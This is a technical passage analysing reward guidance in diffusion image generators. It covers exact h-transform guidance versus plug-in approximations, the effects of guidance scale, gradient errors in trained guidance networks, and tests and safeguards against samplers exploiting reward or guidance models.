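∇ log p*ₜ(xₜ) = ( √ᾱₜ E*[x₀ | xₜ] − xₜ ) / (1 − ᾱₜ).

The difference between these two scores is ∇ log hₜ. Subtracting cancels xₜ and leaves

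∇ log hₜ(xₜ) = √ᾱₜ / (1 − ᾱₜ) · ( E*[x₀ | xₜ] − E[x₀ | xₜ] ).

Jaiswal and Farooque prove this for yes/no constraints, and Kim gives the version for a reward tilt in the notation of flow models. The tilted mean is an average over the same clean samples with different weights, as *Reward Tilting via Semantic Noising* (2026) writes it:

E*[x₀ | xₜ] = E[x₀ exp(λ r(x₀)) | xₜ] / E[exp(λ r(x₀)) | xₜ].

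The exact guidance uses the reward only to weight the clean samples that xₜ might have come from. It does not use the reward's derivative, or its value at a noisy sample or a blurry average. Adding to r any function that is zero on those clean samples therefore leaves the guidance unchanged. Such functions caused the uncontrolled slopes in the linear classifier example.

Fast, shallow ripples like those Srinivas and Fleuret constructed also have almost no effect. A ripple of height 0.001, however steep, changes the relative weight of two clean samples by at most a factor of exp(0.002λ), or 0.2% at λ = 1.

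The formula also limits the strength of the guidance. If no two clean samples are further apart than a distance L, Jaiswal and Farooque's bound is

‖∇ log hₜ‖ ≤ √ᾱₜ L / (1 − ᾱₜ),

however steep or large the reward may be. Naive guidance has no such limit, since its length is λ times the slope of the reward model at a point where nobody trained it.

When the data lie in a flat subspace, so do both averages and their difference. On a curved manifold, the difference can point off the manifold partway through sampling. This does no lasting harm, because the sum of the two terms is the exact score of a noised version of a distribution that gives zero probability to everything outside the data.

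In the two-point example at xₜ = (0, 0), the two data points are equally probable before tilting. With λ = 1, the tilt gives the better one a weight of e and the worse one a weight of 1, so their probabilities become 73% and 27%. This moves the mean from (0, 0) to (0.46, 0). Exact guidance multiplies that shift by √ᾱₜ/(1 − ᾱₜ), which is 1.41, and so adds about (0.65, 0), which points towards the better data point. Naive guidance added (−2.5, 10) and plug-in guidance added (−3.54, 0).

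Changing the reward model's 10x₂ term to 1,000x₂ would not alter this result. Moving the noisy sample to (0, 5) would not alter it either, because the second coordinate carries no information about which data point the sample came from. If exact guidance is followed to the end of the run, it produces the better point 73% of the time, as the tilt requires.

Kim's analysis pinpoints what plug-in guidance gets wrong here. The gradient of the value is

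√ᾱₜ / (1 − ᾱₜ) · Cov(x₀, r(x₀) | xₜ),

and plug-in guidance computes the same covariance after replacing the reward with its tangent at the posterior mean. At (0, 0) the reward is 0.5 and its slope along the data line is −2.5. Extending that tangent gives the better point a reward of −2 and the worse one a reward of 3. Plug-in guidance then pushes, quite consistently, towards the point with the higher imaginary reward.

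### Errors at real samples

Exact guidance does not correct the reward model's errors about real samples, as with the garish pictures in the previous section. If the two-point model wrongly gave (−1, 0) a reward of 2, the weights would be e for the better point and e² for the worse one. Guidance at (0, 0) would then be (−0.65, 0), which is as strong as before but points in the wrong direction.

Few of the reward model's slopes lie in directions where real photographs don't vary at all. Suppose the data are Gaussian with standard deviation s in one direction, and the reward model has a spurious slope b in that direction. On real samples, this slope causes a reward error with standard deviation bs. The exact tilt shifts the mean of the generated samples by λbs², or λbs standard deviations of the data.

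With s = 0.01, b = 10 and λ = 1, the shift is a tenth of a standard deviation. With λ = 100, the undamped strength in one of Dandapanthula and Boffi's FLUX tests, it is ten standard deviations, which is outside the range of real pictures. Using the exact expectation doesn't reduce this shift, because plug-in guidance already has no bias when the data are Gaussian and the reward is linear. A reward that rises steeply along a direction in which real pictures vary only slightly can therefore still push samples outside the real range if the tilt is strong enough.

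In this Gaussian case, the damage depends on λ times an error that appears on real samples, so a developer could in principle measure that error by comparing the reward model with people's judgements on ordinary pictures. This is an important improvement over slopes that lie wholly off the data.

### Guidance scales above 1

The h-transform gives the gradient of log hₜ a coefficient of exactly 1, but users often choose a larger one. Jaiswal and Farooque, for example, used coefficients up to 15 for small photographs and up to 75 with Stable Diffusion, and they state that only a coefficient of 1 gives the exact transform.

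As in classifier-free guidance, a scale s extends the line between two clean estimates. It replaces the posterior mean x̂ by

x̂ + s (x̂* − x̂),

where x̂* is the tilted mean. At s = 1 this is x̂*, an average of real samples. At s = 5 in the two-point example it is (2.31, 0), and no weighting of (1, 0) and (−1, 0) has that average. Raising λ to 5 instead gives (0.99, 0).

The finished samples can still be fine. If the sampler has exact scores, starts from pure noise and adds fresh noise at each step, then with s = 5 and λ = 1 it ends at the better point with a probability of 99.6%, compared with 99.3% for the exact tilt at λ = 5. This difference is harmless here because every sample ends at a data point.

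They differ because hₜˢ is not the conditional expectation of exp(sλ r(x₀)). *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) warns that if each noisy distribution is multiplied by a chosen function, a deterministic sampler generally does not follow the resulting family, even with exact scores. The family must consist of noised versions of one clean distribution, which the h-function guarantees but its powers generally do not.

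For continuous data, *What does guidance do?* (Chidambaram, Gatmiry and colleagues, 2024) studies mixtures of distributions in which each component represents a class. It proves that samples concentrate near the boundary of the region the class occupies as the guidance scale grows, and that if the learned score has any error, a large enough scale produces samples outside the region the data occupies. Exact class probabilities do not prevent this, because a large scale moves the sampler to places where small errors in the score matter.

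The choice of sampler also changes the resulting distribution. *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance* (2026) cites Bradley and Nakkiran's result that guided sampling with fresh noise and guided deterministic sampling produce different distributions, and that neither is the intended tilt. It adds that developers routinely distil guided samplers into single networks, which inherit any distortion. A reward tilt of such a network therefore starts from a distribution that guidance has already distorted.

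Mirafzali and Marinescu call guidance "a controlled departure from the h-transform", but they also report work in which guidance reproduces the target distribution for high-dimensional Gaussian mixtures, provided the number of classes grows more slowly than exponentially with the dimension. With exponentially many classes, guidance still distorts the distribution. It is unclear which case is closer to a preference reward, which ranks pictures on a continuous scale. Their survey also describes a correction that runs many samples in parallel, weights them by the terms that scaled guidance leaves out, and resamples them.

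Jaiswal and Farooque's experiments show the harm in practice. One of their constraints required more than 5% of the pixels in a CIFAR-10 picture to be clearly red. At a scale of 5, every guided picture already met it. Raising the scale to 15 therefore could not improve compliance, but the FID against real pictures that met the constraint worsened from 58.2 to 93.1. A formula checks the constraint correctly on every picture, so reward error cannot explain the decline. However, they used a trained estimate of hₜ, and a larger scale also magnifies its errors.

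Other changes to the step length also have drawbacks. The exact step is long when few of the possible clean samples meet a constraint, because the two averages are then far apart, and short when most do. Jaiswal and Farooque kept the average step length at each noise level unchanged but made every sample's step the same length. With two constraints and three separately trained classifiers, the share of pictures that met the constraint fell by 17.0 to 18.5 percentage points, while FID changed by less than 1.2. Dandapanthula and Boffi also removed the differences in length between samples in their FLUX tests, by rescaling every gradient to length 1.

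### Whose clean samples the average covers

The conditional expectation can average over either of two populations of clean samples. The data version of hₜ uses real samples that could have produced xₜ, while the model version uses samples the diffusion model would generate from xₜ. Uehara and colleagues define the reward tilt on the pretrained model's distribution, so the model version is the appropriate one.

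The two versions coincide if the model's reverse process reproduces the true posterior of the clean sample. Jaiswal and Farooque state in Proposition 3 that otherwise they differ by an amount that depends on the error in the model's score, not on how either version is estimated. The gap at xₜ is the score error multiplied by the gradient of the data version, summed along each of the model's paths from xₜ and averaged over those paths. Score errors therefore matter most where a small change in the noisy sample strongly affects the expected outcome.

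When the model's score is imperfect, only the model version gives an exact h-transform of the sampler in use. The difference-of-means formula is then approximate, because it relies on the true relation between clean and noisy samples. But the model version also includes the model's mistakes in the average.

Suppose the generator in the two-point example produces the flawed sample (0, 1) once in 1,000 runs and otherwise produces the two real points equally often. The reward model gives the flawed sample 10.5, because nothing in its training constrained the slope along x₂. At λ = 1, samples from the exact tilt of the generator's own distribution would be this flawed sample 95% of the time. The off-manifold slope still affects the result, but through the reward's values at the generator's errors rather than through its gradient. The data version gives the flawed sample no weight, since it never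 occurs among real samples, but does not correct the generator's error either.

An exact h-function for Su and colleagues' video generator would likewise have reproduced their reward model's initial preference for generated over real video.

Jaiswal and Farooque measured how far apart the two versions were for a real model. They trained a network on noised real pictures to predict whether the finished picture would meet the red-pixel constraint, then compared its predicted probabilities with actual frequencies on real pictures and on the diffusion model's own runs. With 1,000 sampling steps, the average error was 0.051 in both cases. With 100 steps, it was 0.049 on real pictures but 0.155 on the model's runs, because the coarser sampler raised the share of pictures that met the constraint from 31.5% to 46.0%. For a brightness constraint, whose rate barely changed, the two errors stayed nearly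 equal. The size of the gap for a given diffusion model can therefore depend on the sampler and the reward. Guidance still worked with 100 steps, and a scale of 2 made 99.5% of pictures meet whichever constraint was used.

The gap is largest early in the run, when noise is high and each average approaches the average over its whole population. At low noise, xₜ nearly determines the clean sample, so the choice of population hardly matters. Kim quantifies this with the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's and the data's posteriors, averaged over the model's noisy samples. This averaged divergence is zero without noise, never decreases as noise is added, and equals the full divergence between the two populations at pure noise.

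In a text-to-image system, the populations can differ even if the generator makes no mistakes. The stitched value model learned from dataset images with an empty prompt, while users generate images for specific prompts. At high noise, its gradient therefore reflects which dataset images score well rather than which images of the requested scene do. Kim found that, on Stable Diffusion 3.5, a single guidance step with this model raised the HPSv2 reward less than half as much at high noise as at low noise. That agrees with the analysis, but plug-in guidance showed a similar decline, and exact guidance would also weaken when xₜ contains little information about the finished image.

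## Whether a trained guidance network has the right gradient

With the exact h-function, the reward model's untrained slopes would no longer matter, but a developer has only a network trained to approximate that function. The sampler uses the network's gradient, even though the training loss is computed from its output.

### What the training loss controls

A guidance network learns to predict a clean sample's label or reward from a noisy version of it. Suppose 30% of the clean samples that could have produced a given noisy sample meet some yes/no condition. A prediction c then has an expected squared error of 0.3(1 − c)² + 0.7c², which is smallest at c = 0.3. Jaiswal and Farooque prove that the best prediction is the conditional expectation for any yes/no constraint, so a program that only checks finished samples provides enough information to train a guidance network.

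With the target exp(λ r(x₀)), rare samples can dominate the average. At λ = 5, rewards of 0 and 1 become targets of 1 and 148. If only 1% of the compatible clean samples have a reward of 1, they account for 60% of hₜ. A network that has seen few such samples will estimate hₜ badly.

In *Efficient Controllable Diffusion via Optimal Classifier Guidance*, Oertell, Sun and colleagues (2025) instead train a network to predict a histogram of the possible final rewards. They compute the average of exp(λ r) from the histogram, so a user can change λ without retraining. They also point out that if no reward exceeds 0, exp(λ r) lies between 0 and 1 and can serve as the probability of a made-up label. Guidance towards the reward tilt then becomes classifier guidance, which makes theorems about classifiers relevant to rewards.

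Sahu and colleagues prove one such theorem. They measure a classifier's error by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the true and predicted class probabilities, averaged over samples, which is the quantity that cross-entropy training reduces. Their Theorem 3.1 states that this error can vanish while the gradient error does not. The theorem requires only that the true probability be differentiable and that some samples leave the class uncertain. Its proof adds a ripple to the true probability wherever the class is not nearly certain:

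p̂ₙ(y | x) = p(y | x) (1 + δₙ sin(n x₁))

The ripple changes the log-probability by at most about δₙ, but it changes the slope by up to about nδₙ. If δₙ = 1/n, the ripple's height shrinks toward zero as n grows, but the slope error stays the same size. If δₙ = 1/√n, the height still shrinks toward zero, but the slope error grows without limit.

They checked this numerically with 50-dimensional Gaussian inputs and a true probability of 0.5 + 0.3 tanh(x₁). As n rose from 10 to 1,000 with δₙ = 1/n, the KL divergence fell from about 2 × 10⁻³ to 2 × 10⁻⁷, while the mean squared gradient error stayed near 0.343. The true gradient has a mean squared length of about 0.18, so a classifier with almost perfect probabilities had a gradient that was mostly error. With δₙ = 1/√n, the gradient error rose from about 4 to about 300, even though the probabilities kept improving.

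These ripples are constructed by hand, and training does not necessarily produce them. Like those of Srinivas and Fleuret, they are also too shallow to explain a large rise in a score. The theorem shows that a low loss does not guarantee a correct gradient, but exploitation requires a slope that persists over some distance.

### When a small loss does bound the gradient error

Theorem 3.3 of Sahu and colleagues gives a guarantee for smooth classifiers. It assumes that the data lie in a bounded region and that the classifier's log-probability is twice differentiable, with derivatives inside limits that the true class probability also satisfies. If the KL divergence is at most ε², the mean squared gradient error is then at most of order

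dε / σₜ²,

where d is the number of dimensions and σₜ² = 1 − ᾱₜ is the variance of the noise. This leaves out logarithmic factors and a division by the overall probability of the class. Theorem 3.7 constructs classifiers that meet every condition and whose gradient error falls only in proportion to ε, so no better rate is possible under these assumptions.

The bound is loose for images because the guidance term is much shorter than the score. The theorem limits the gradient error to roughly a fraction ε of the score's mean squared length, which is about d/σₜ². In Jaiswal and Farooque's CIFAR-10 runs, the classifier's gradient multiplied by σₜ had an average length of at most about 0.53 at the noise levels they list, while the noise that the denoiser predicts has a length of about 55. The squared ratio is about 1 in 11,000. Even ignoring the constants, the KL divergence would have to be below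 about 10⁻⁸ for the theorem to guarantee an error smaller than the guidance.

The smoothness conditions are also strict. Sahu and colleagues note that some of their limits on the derivatives may not hold for typical deep classifiers. Many networks use the activation function ReLU, max(z, 0), which is not differentiable at zero.

One experiment fitted a Gaussian mixture to 50-dimensional data drawn from a Gaussian mixture. The KL divergence and the gradient error both fell as the training set grew from 200 to 5,000 samples. This is encouraging, but the test was easy because the fitted model had the same form as the distribution that generated the data.

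Their test on noisy handwritten digits is closer to practice. They trained two classifiers with the same layers but different activation functions. One used smooth functions (GELU and tanh) and the other used kinked ones (ReLU and Hardtanh). The two had nearly the same accuracy (86.7% and 86.1%) and cross-entropy loss (0.4013 and 0.4018), but the smooth classifier had significantly smaller gradients and second derivatives. They then used each classifier to guide a diffusion model. A separate classifier trained on clean digits recognised the requested digit more often in the samples guided by the smooth classifier.

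Two networks with nearly the same loss can therefore guide sampling differently. But because the test used only one network of each kind, it cannot separate the effect of smoothness from other effects of the activation functions. The network with shorter gradients also gave its sampler less guidance at the same scale.

### Why noisy inputs help, and where the help fades

Training on noisy samples reduces the steady slopes that the ripple argument leaves out. In the earlier classifier with logit x₁ + 10·x₂, the second weight never changed because x₂ was always 0 in the clean training data. Noise with standard deviation σ makes x₂ nonzero in almost every example, so the weight of 10 adds a random error of typical size 10σ to the logit. This error raises the loss, so training pushes the weight towards zero. Noise also shrinks the leftover random weights in the theorem of Melamed and colleagues,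 since the noisy inputs no longer lie in a subspace.

The training pressure against the slope of 10 depends on σ. For a sample equally likely to belong to either class, a small logit error Δ raises the expected cross-entropy by about Δ²/8, so this slope raises it by about 12.5σ².

Shen and colleagues describe another effect of noise in their Proposition 3.2. Take any loss whose absolute value is at most C, even one with sudden jumps, and average it over Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. The slope of the averaged loss is at most

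C √(2/π) / σ.

| Noise level σ | Extra loss caused by the slope of 10 | Steepest possible slope after averaging, for C = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 8 |
| 0.01 | 0.00125 | 80 |
| 0.001 | 0.0000125 | 800 |

The proposition concerns a bounded loss averaged over added noise, not a network trained on noisy inputs, and cross-entropy is unbounded. It still makes a smoother gradient plausible, which fits the recognisable shapes that Shen and colleagues got from a noise-trained classifier.

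Both effects weaken as the noise vanishes. At σ = 0.001, the false slope adds so little to the training loss that ordinary training would hardly correct it, and averaging hardly limits the slope. The noise gets this low in the last steps of a run, when the sampler settles texture and fine detail. A guidance network is therefore most like a classifier trained on clean images in the steps where a fine adversarial pattern could stay in the picture.

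The guidance scale determines how much this matters. For the undecided sample, the slope of the log-probability along x₂ is half the logit's, or 5. At a scale of 1, it balances the denoiser's pull at a distance of 5σ² from the data. When σ = 0.01, that distance is 0.05 noise standard deviations, well inside the range covered in training, so a slope small enough to barely affect the training loss does little harm. At a scale of 15, the balance point is 0.75 standard deviations away, and at 75 it is 3.75, where training samples almost never fall.

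### Gradients measured in a trained network

Jaiswal and Farooque compared a trained network's gradient with an independent estimate of the correct gradient. The network predicted whether a noisy image would turn into a handwritten 3. To make the estimate, they ran the frozen diffusion model 1,000 times from each noisy image and took the difference between the average 3 and the average of all results, because the exact guidance term is proportional to this difference. They used 50 noisy images at each noise level. The table gives the cosine between the network's gradient and the estimate, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

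| Noising step, out of 1,000 | Root-mean-square error in the predicted probability | Cosine with the reference gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.190 | −0.15 |
| 200 | 0.161 | −0.07 |
| 300 | 0.141 | 0.24 |
| 400 | 0.173 | 0.47 |
| 500 | 0.170 | 0.50 |
| 700 | 0.048 | 0.54 |
| 900 | 0.031 | 0.50 |

From step 400 onwards, the gradient is clearly informative, because its cosine with the reference is well above the magnitude of about 0.04 that is typical for two random directions in 784 dimensions. But a cosine of 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees, so only a quarter of the gradient's squared length lies in the reference direction. Some of the mismatch may come from the reference, which uses a limited number of runs and is based on the diffusion model rather than the data.

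The error in the predicted probability is a poor guide to the error in the gradient. Between steps 400 and 900, the probability error shrinks more than fivefold, while the cosine between the predicted and true gradients barely changes. At high noise, almost every image has about the same chance of becoming a 3, so even a constant prediction, which has zero gradient, would be accurate there.

Jaiswal and Farooque do not interpret the cosines at step 300 and below. They had to exclude half of the images at those steps because runs from them produced almost no 3s. For the other half, nearly every run produced a 3, and the reference depends on the few runs that did not. The near-zero cosines are therefore not good evidence that the gradient is wrong. However, there is also no evidence that it is right at these low-noise steps, where theory gives the most reason for concern.

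A gradient that is only partly aligned with the right one can still guide well. On QM9, a collection of small molecules, Jaiswal and Farooque guided a generator towards molecules that pass a filter based on weight and hydrogen bonding. At a guidance scale of 10, the share that passed rose from 54.3% to 96.8%, while the share of distinct molecules fell from 98.0% to 83.2%. When they instead chose among candidates at each step, without a gradient, 96.0% passed and 97.8% were distinct, but this took much longer.

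On Stable Diffusion 1.5, pictures had to be almost grey to meet the constraint. Guidance at a scale of 75 raised compliance from 7.2% to 60.0%, and the FID against real grey pictures improved from 109.9 to 98.2. Candidate selection reached 9.0% with 16 times the compute. A wrong component in the gradient may do limited damage if it changes direction from step to step or if the denoiser removes it.

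The length of the gradient also carries information. Jaiswal and Farooque found that steps of equal length lowered compliance on CIFAR-10 by 17.0 to 18.5 percentage points. They then gave longer steps to samples the classifier rated less likely to comply, in inverse proportion to the predicted probability. This recovered 35 to 46% of the loss for one constraint and 60 to 69% for the other. Equal steps also lowered compliance in all 26 other configurations they tried, by 1.1 to 22.4 points.

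Fixing the gradient's length at every noise level as well does more damage. By step 750, the CIFAR-10 classifiers' accuracy was within 1.3 points of always guessing the more common answer. Their gradients there are short and contain little information, so rescaling them to a standard length mostly magnifies error. For the red-pixel constraint, rescaled guidance at a scale of 5 made every picture comply, but the FID was 187.0, compared with 62.8 when the same classifier's gradient kept its natural length. Many of the pictures made with rescaled guidance were a red field with a small object in it.

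### Testing for exploitation of the guidance network

A sampler can exploit a guidance network without exploiting the reward model behind it, by raising the network's estimate but not the reward of the finished sample. Jaiswal and Farooque's experiments are well suited to detecting this, because a formula can be used to check whether a finished picture meets each pixel constraint. With their own network at a scale of 5, between 95.9% and 100% of CIFAR-10 pictures met each of four constraints. If the sampler had often exploited the network, many more pictures would have failed.

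The sampler may have exploited the guidance network on the harder tasks. On Stable Diffusion, 40% of the guided pictures were not grey enough. On CIFAR-10, a separate classifier rejected 28.5% of the samples guided towards cats at a scale of 15. These failures could mean that the sampler exploited the guidance network or that the guidance was too weak. The compliance rate alone can't distinguish between the two, because that depends on whether the network gave the rejected pictures a high probability, which would indicate exploitation, or a low one, which would indicate weak guidance.

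Calibration tests come closer to checking the gradient, but they need to include samples from guided runs. Jaiswal and Farooque tested calibration only on noised real pictures and samples from unguided runs. Guidance moves samples away from these and towards inputs that the network scores highly, so inputs that it scores too highly should be overrepresented among guided samples.

A direct test would take noisy samples from guided runs, finish each one many times with guidance off, and compare the network's predicted chance of compliance with the fraction of completions that comply. If the network gives a group of samples a 90% chance and only half of the completions comply, guidance has moved the samples to a region where the network overestimates that chance. Guidance must be off because the h-function describes what the unguided model would do. Leaving it on could push more samples into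 compliance in later steps and hide the overestimate.

### When guidance changes the samples

The mismatch between training and use is called distribution shift, or covariate shift when only the inputs change. In the worst case Oertell and colleagues give for the reward tilt, with rewards between −R and 0, some samples can be exp(λR) times as probable under guidance as in training. With R = 1 and λ = 5, that is about 148 times. A network can have a low average error in training because its errors fall on rare samples, and guidance may make those samples common.

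A bound by Sahu and colleagues gets worse for the same reason. In their Theorem 3.9, the contribution of gradient error to the final sampling error includes the factor

γ² / P(y)^γ,

where γ is the guidance scale and P(y) is the overall probability of the class. For a class that makes up 10% of the data, the factor is 10 at γ = 1 and 2.5 million at γ = 5. Actual errors need not grow nearly so fast, but the theorem gives a user who raises the scale very little assurance.

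Oertell and colleagues' remedy, which they call SLCD, is to train on the samples that guidance produces:

1. Run the guided sampler to a randomly chosen noise level.
2. Finish the sample without guidance and record its reward.
3. Add the noisy sample and its reward to all earlier training data, retrain the network and repeat.

The idea comes from DAgger, which trains a model to imitate an expert by collecting the expert's corrections in the situations the model's own actions lead to. Turning guidance off in the second step keeps the target correct, because the network still learns what the unguided diffusion model would do from that point.

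They prove that the guided distribution approaches the reward tilt as the rounds continue, but one of their assumptions rules out the problem that Sahu and colleagues study. They assume that the difference between two candidate networks' guidance gradients is at most a constant times the difference between their estimates of the h-function. Taken literally, this means that two candidates that agree at a point must also have the same gradient there. Two candidates whose difference ripples across zero violate this assumption, as do most flexible families of functions. The theorem therefore addresses where the network is accurate, and assumes that accurate values bring accurate gradients.

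In experiments on Stable Diffusion 1.5, SLCD raised the median Aesthetic Score from 5.62 to 6.31. Best-of-N reached 6.11, and DPS, the plug-in method, stayed at 5.61. With small file size as the reward, SLCD cut the median size by 87%. The reward function itself scored the finished pictures, so these gains are not just the guidance network's own estimates. At the same reward, SLCD's pictures also stayed closer to the original model's, as measured by FID, than those from two selection methods did.

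Rewards rose with the number of rounds, which Oertell and colleagues take as confirmation that retraining reduces the shift. But each round also adds training data, which might have helped regardless of its source. A control with the same number of extra unguided samples would settle this. Retraining does not change the reward function. When the reward favored smaller files, the guided model shrank its subjects, moved them to the edge of the frame or simplified the scene.

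Distribution shift can also make guidance too weak. Guo, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *DOHF*, built a two-dimensional test with 99% of the data in one cluster and 1% in another. Each point is weighted by its probability of belonging to the rare cluster, so exact guidance would put nearly every sample there. A guidance network trained only on unguided samples raised the rare cluster's share of samples from 1.12% to 14.88%. Their method, which re-estimates the guidance term on its latest samples and trains it into the generator, reached 100% with a tenth as many updates.

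The two methods differ in more than their training samples. The second also alters the generator's weights and applies the reward again in each round, so its target tilt grows stronger. A network trained only on ordinary samples can still guide a generator toward rare outcomes. Jaiswal and Farooque raised their red-pixel threshold until only 498 of 50,000 training pictures met it. The unguided model's samples met it 1.7% of the time. At a guidance scale of 2, two separately trained networks raised that to 95.5% and 99.0%, without any training on guided samples. A pixel count may be much easier to learn than a preference, so it is hard to say which result applies better to reward models.

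### Preference models trained on noisy images

A reward model that already accepts noisy samples might seem to be a ready-made guidance network. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards*, train one called DiNa-LRM on top of a pretrained diffusion model. They take two images that people have compared, add noise to both and train the network to predict the recorded choice. If the noisy images get scores r_a and r_b, the predicted probability that people preferred image a is

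Φ( (r_a − r_b) / √(2 s(t)²) ), with s(t)² = 2σ(t)² + 0.01,

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution and σ(t) is the noise level. More noise means a less confident prediction for the same difference in score.

This is not the regression that yields the h-function, but a simple case shows what it does estimate. Suppose that choices between clean images follow the same kind of formula with a fixed variance c². Suppose also that, given its noisy version, each clean image has a reward that is Gaussian with mean m and variance v, independently of the other image. Averaging over the possible clean images gives a true choice probability of

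Φ( (m_a − m_b) / √(c² + v_a + v_b) ).

If the variance built into the model, 2s(t)², equals c² + v_a + v_b, the learned score equals m, the value E[r(x₀) | xₜ], up to a constant. Exact guidance needs the soft value, which in this case is m + λv/2. The value and the soft value have the same gradient only where the uncertainty v does not depend on the noisy image. If the built-in variance is four times too large, the learned differences in score and the gradient are both twice too large.

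The training loss distorts the scale further. Liu and colleagues use a fidelity loss, 1 − √p̂, where p̂ is the probability the model gives to the choice people made. If people choose image a 70% of the time, the expected loss is smallest when the model predicts 84%, whereas cross-entropy would be smallest at 70%. They also add the same noise to both images, which the calculation above does not allow for. DiNa-LRM's estimate is therefore closer to a stretched version of the value than to the h-function, and anyone using it for guidance would have to tune the scale separately at each noise level.

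Training on noisy images improved the model's predictions. Averaged over four sets of human preferences, the version trained at all noise levels agreed with people 71.5% of the time, compared with 64.9% for a version trained only on clean images. The noise-trained version was most accurate on moderately noisy images. Like the calibration tests above, these results are about the model's outputs, not its gradient.

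Liu and colleagues used the gradient for fine-tuning, not for guidance. Over 150 training steps, the PickScore of the generated images rose along with DiNa-LRM's own score, which suggests that the gradient was useful at first. Longer runs produced spurious objects and drifts in style. Noisy inputs therefore did not prevent exploitation, as was also the case for the video reward model of Su and colleagues.

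### Which safeguards the evidence supports

Training on noise at every level has the strongest support. It pushes the network to remove false slopes, and in GradCheck, guidance worked only with this training. There is also good evidence for keeping the gradient's natural length, because Jaiswal and Farooque varied the length separately from the direction and saw the same effect with three classifiers. Theory and the rise in FID at large scales both support a moderate guidance scale, although it may lower compliance.

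Smoothness is promising but less well tested. Smooth activation functions have little downside, and the digit experiment is a reason to prefer them. A developer can also penalise steep gradients during training. Jaiswal and Farooque cite Chang and others, who learn the h-function this way and prove guarantees for weights that never come close to zero. These guarantees cover the weight exp(λ r) if the reward is bounded, but they don't cover a yes/no constraint. In experiments by Kawar and colleagues, adversarial training of a noise-trained classifier gave only a small improvement.

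Retraining on guided samples addresses a real mismatch, and the process already collects the unguided completions needed to test for exploitation. A developer could set some of these completions aside before each round and compare their rewards with the network's predictions. If the network's overestimates shrank from round to round, that would be much better evidence that retraining works than a rising reward would be.

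Switching guidance off for the last steps would avoid the noise levels where training protects the gradient least. Jaiswal and Farooque cite a finding by Kynkäänniemi and others that limiting guidance to a range of noise levels improves image quality. Quality could improve for reasons other than reduced exploitation, so a test for exploitation would compare full and shortened guidance at the same final reward and check whether shortened guidance produces fewer fine patterns that do not raise other reward models' scores.
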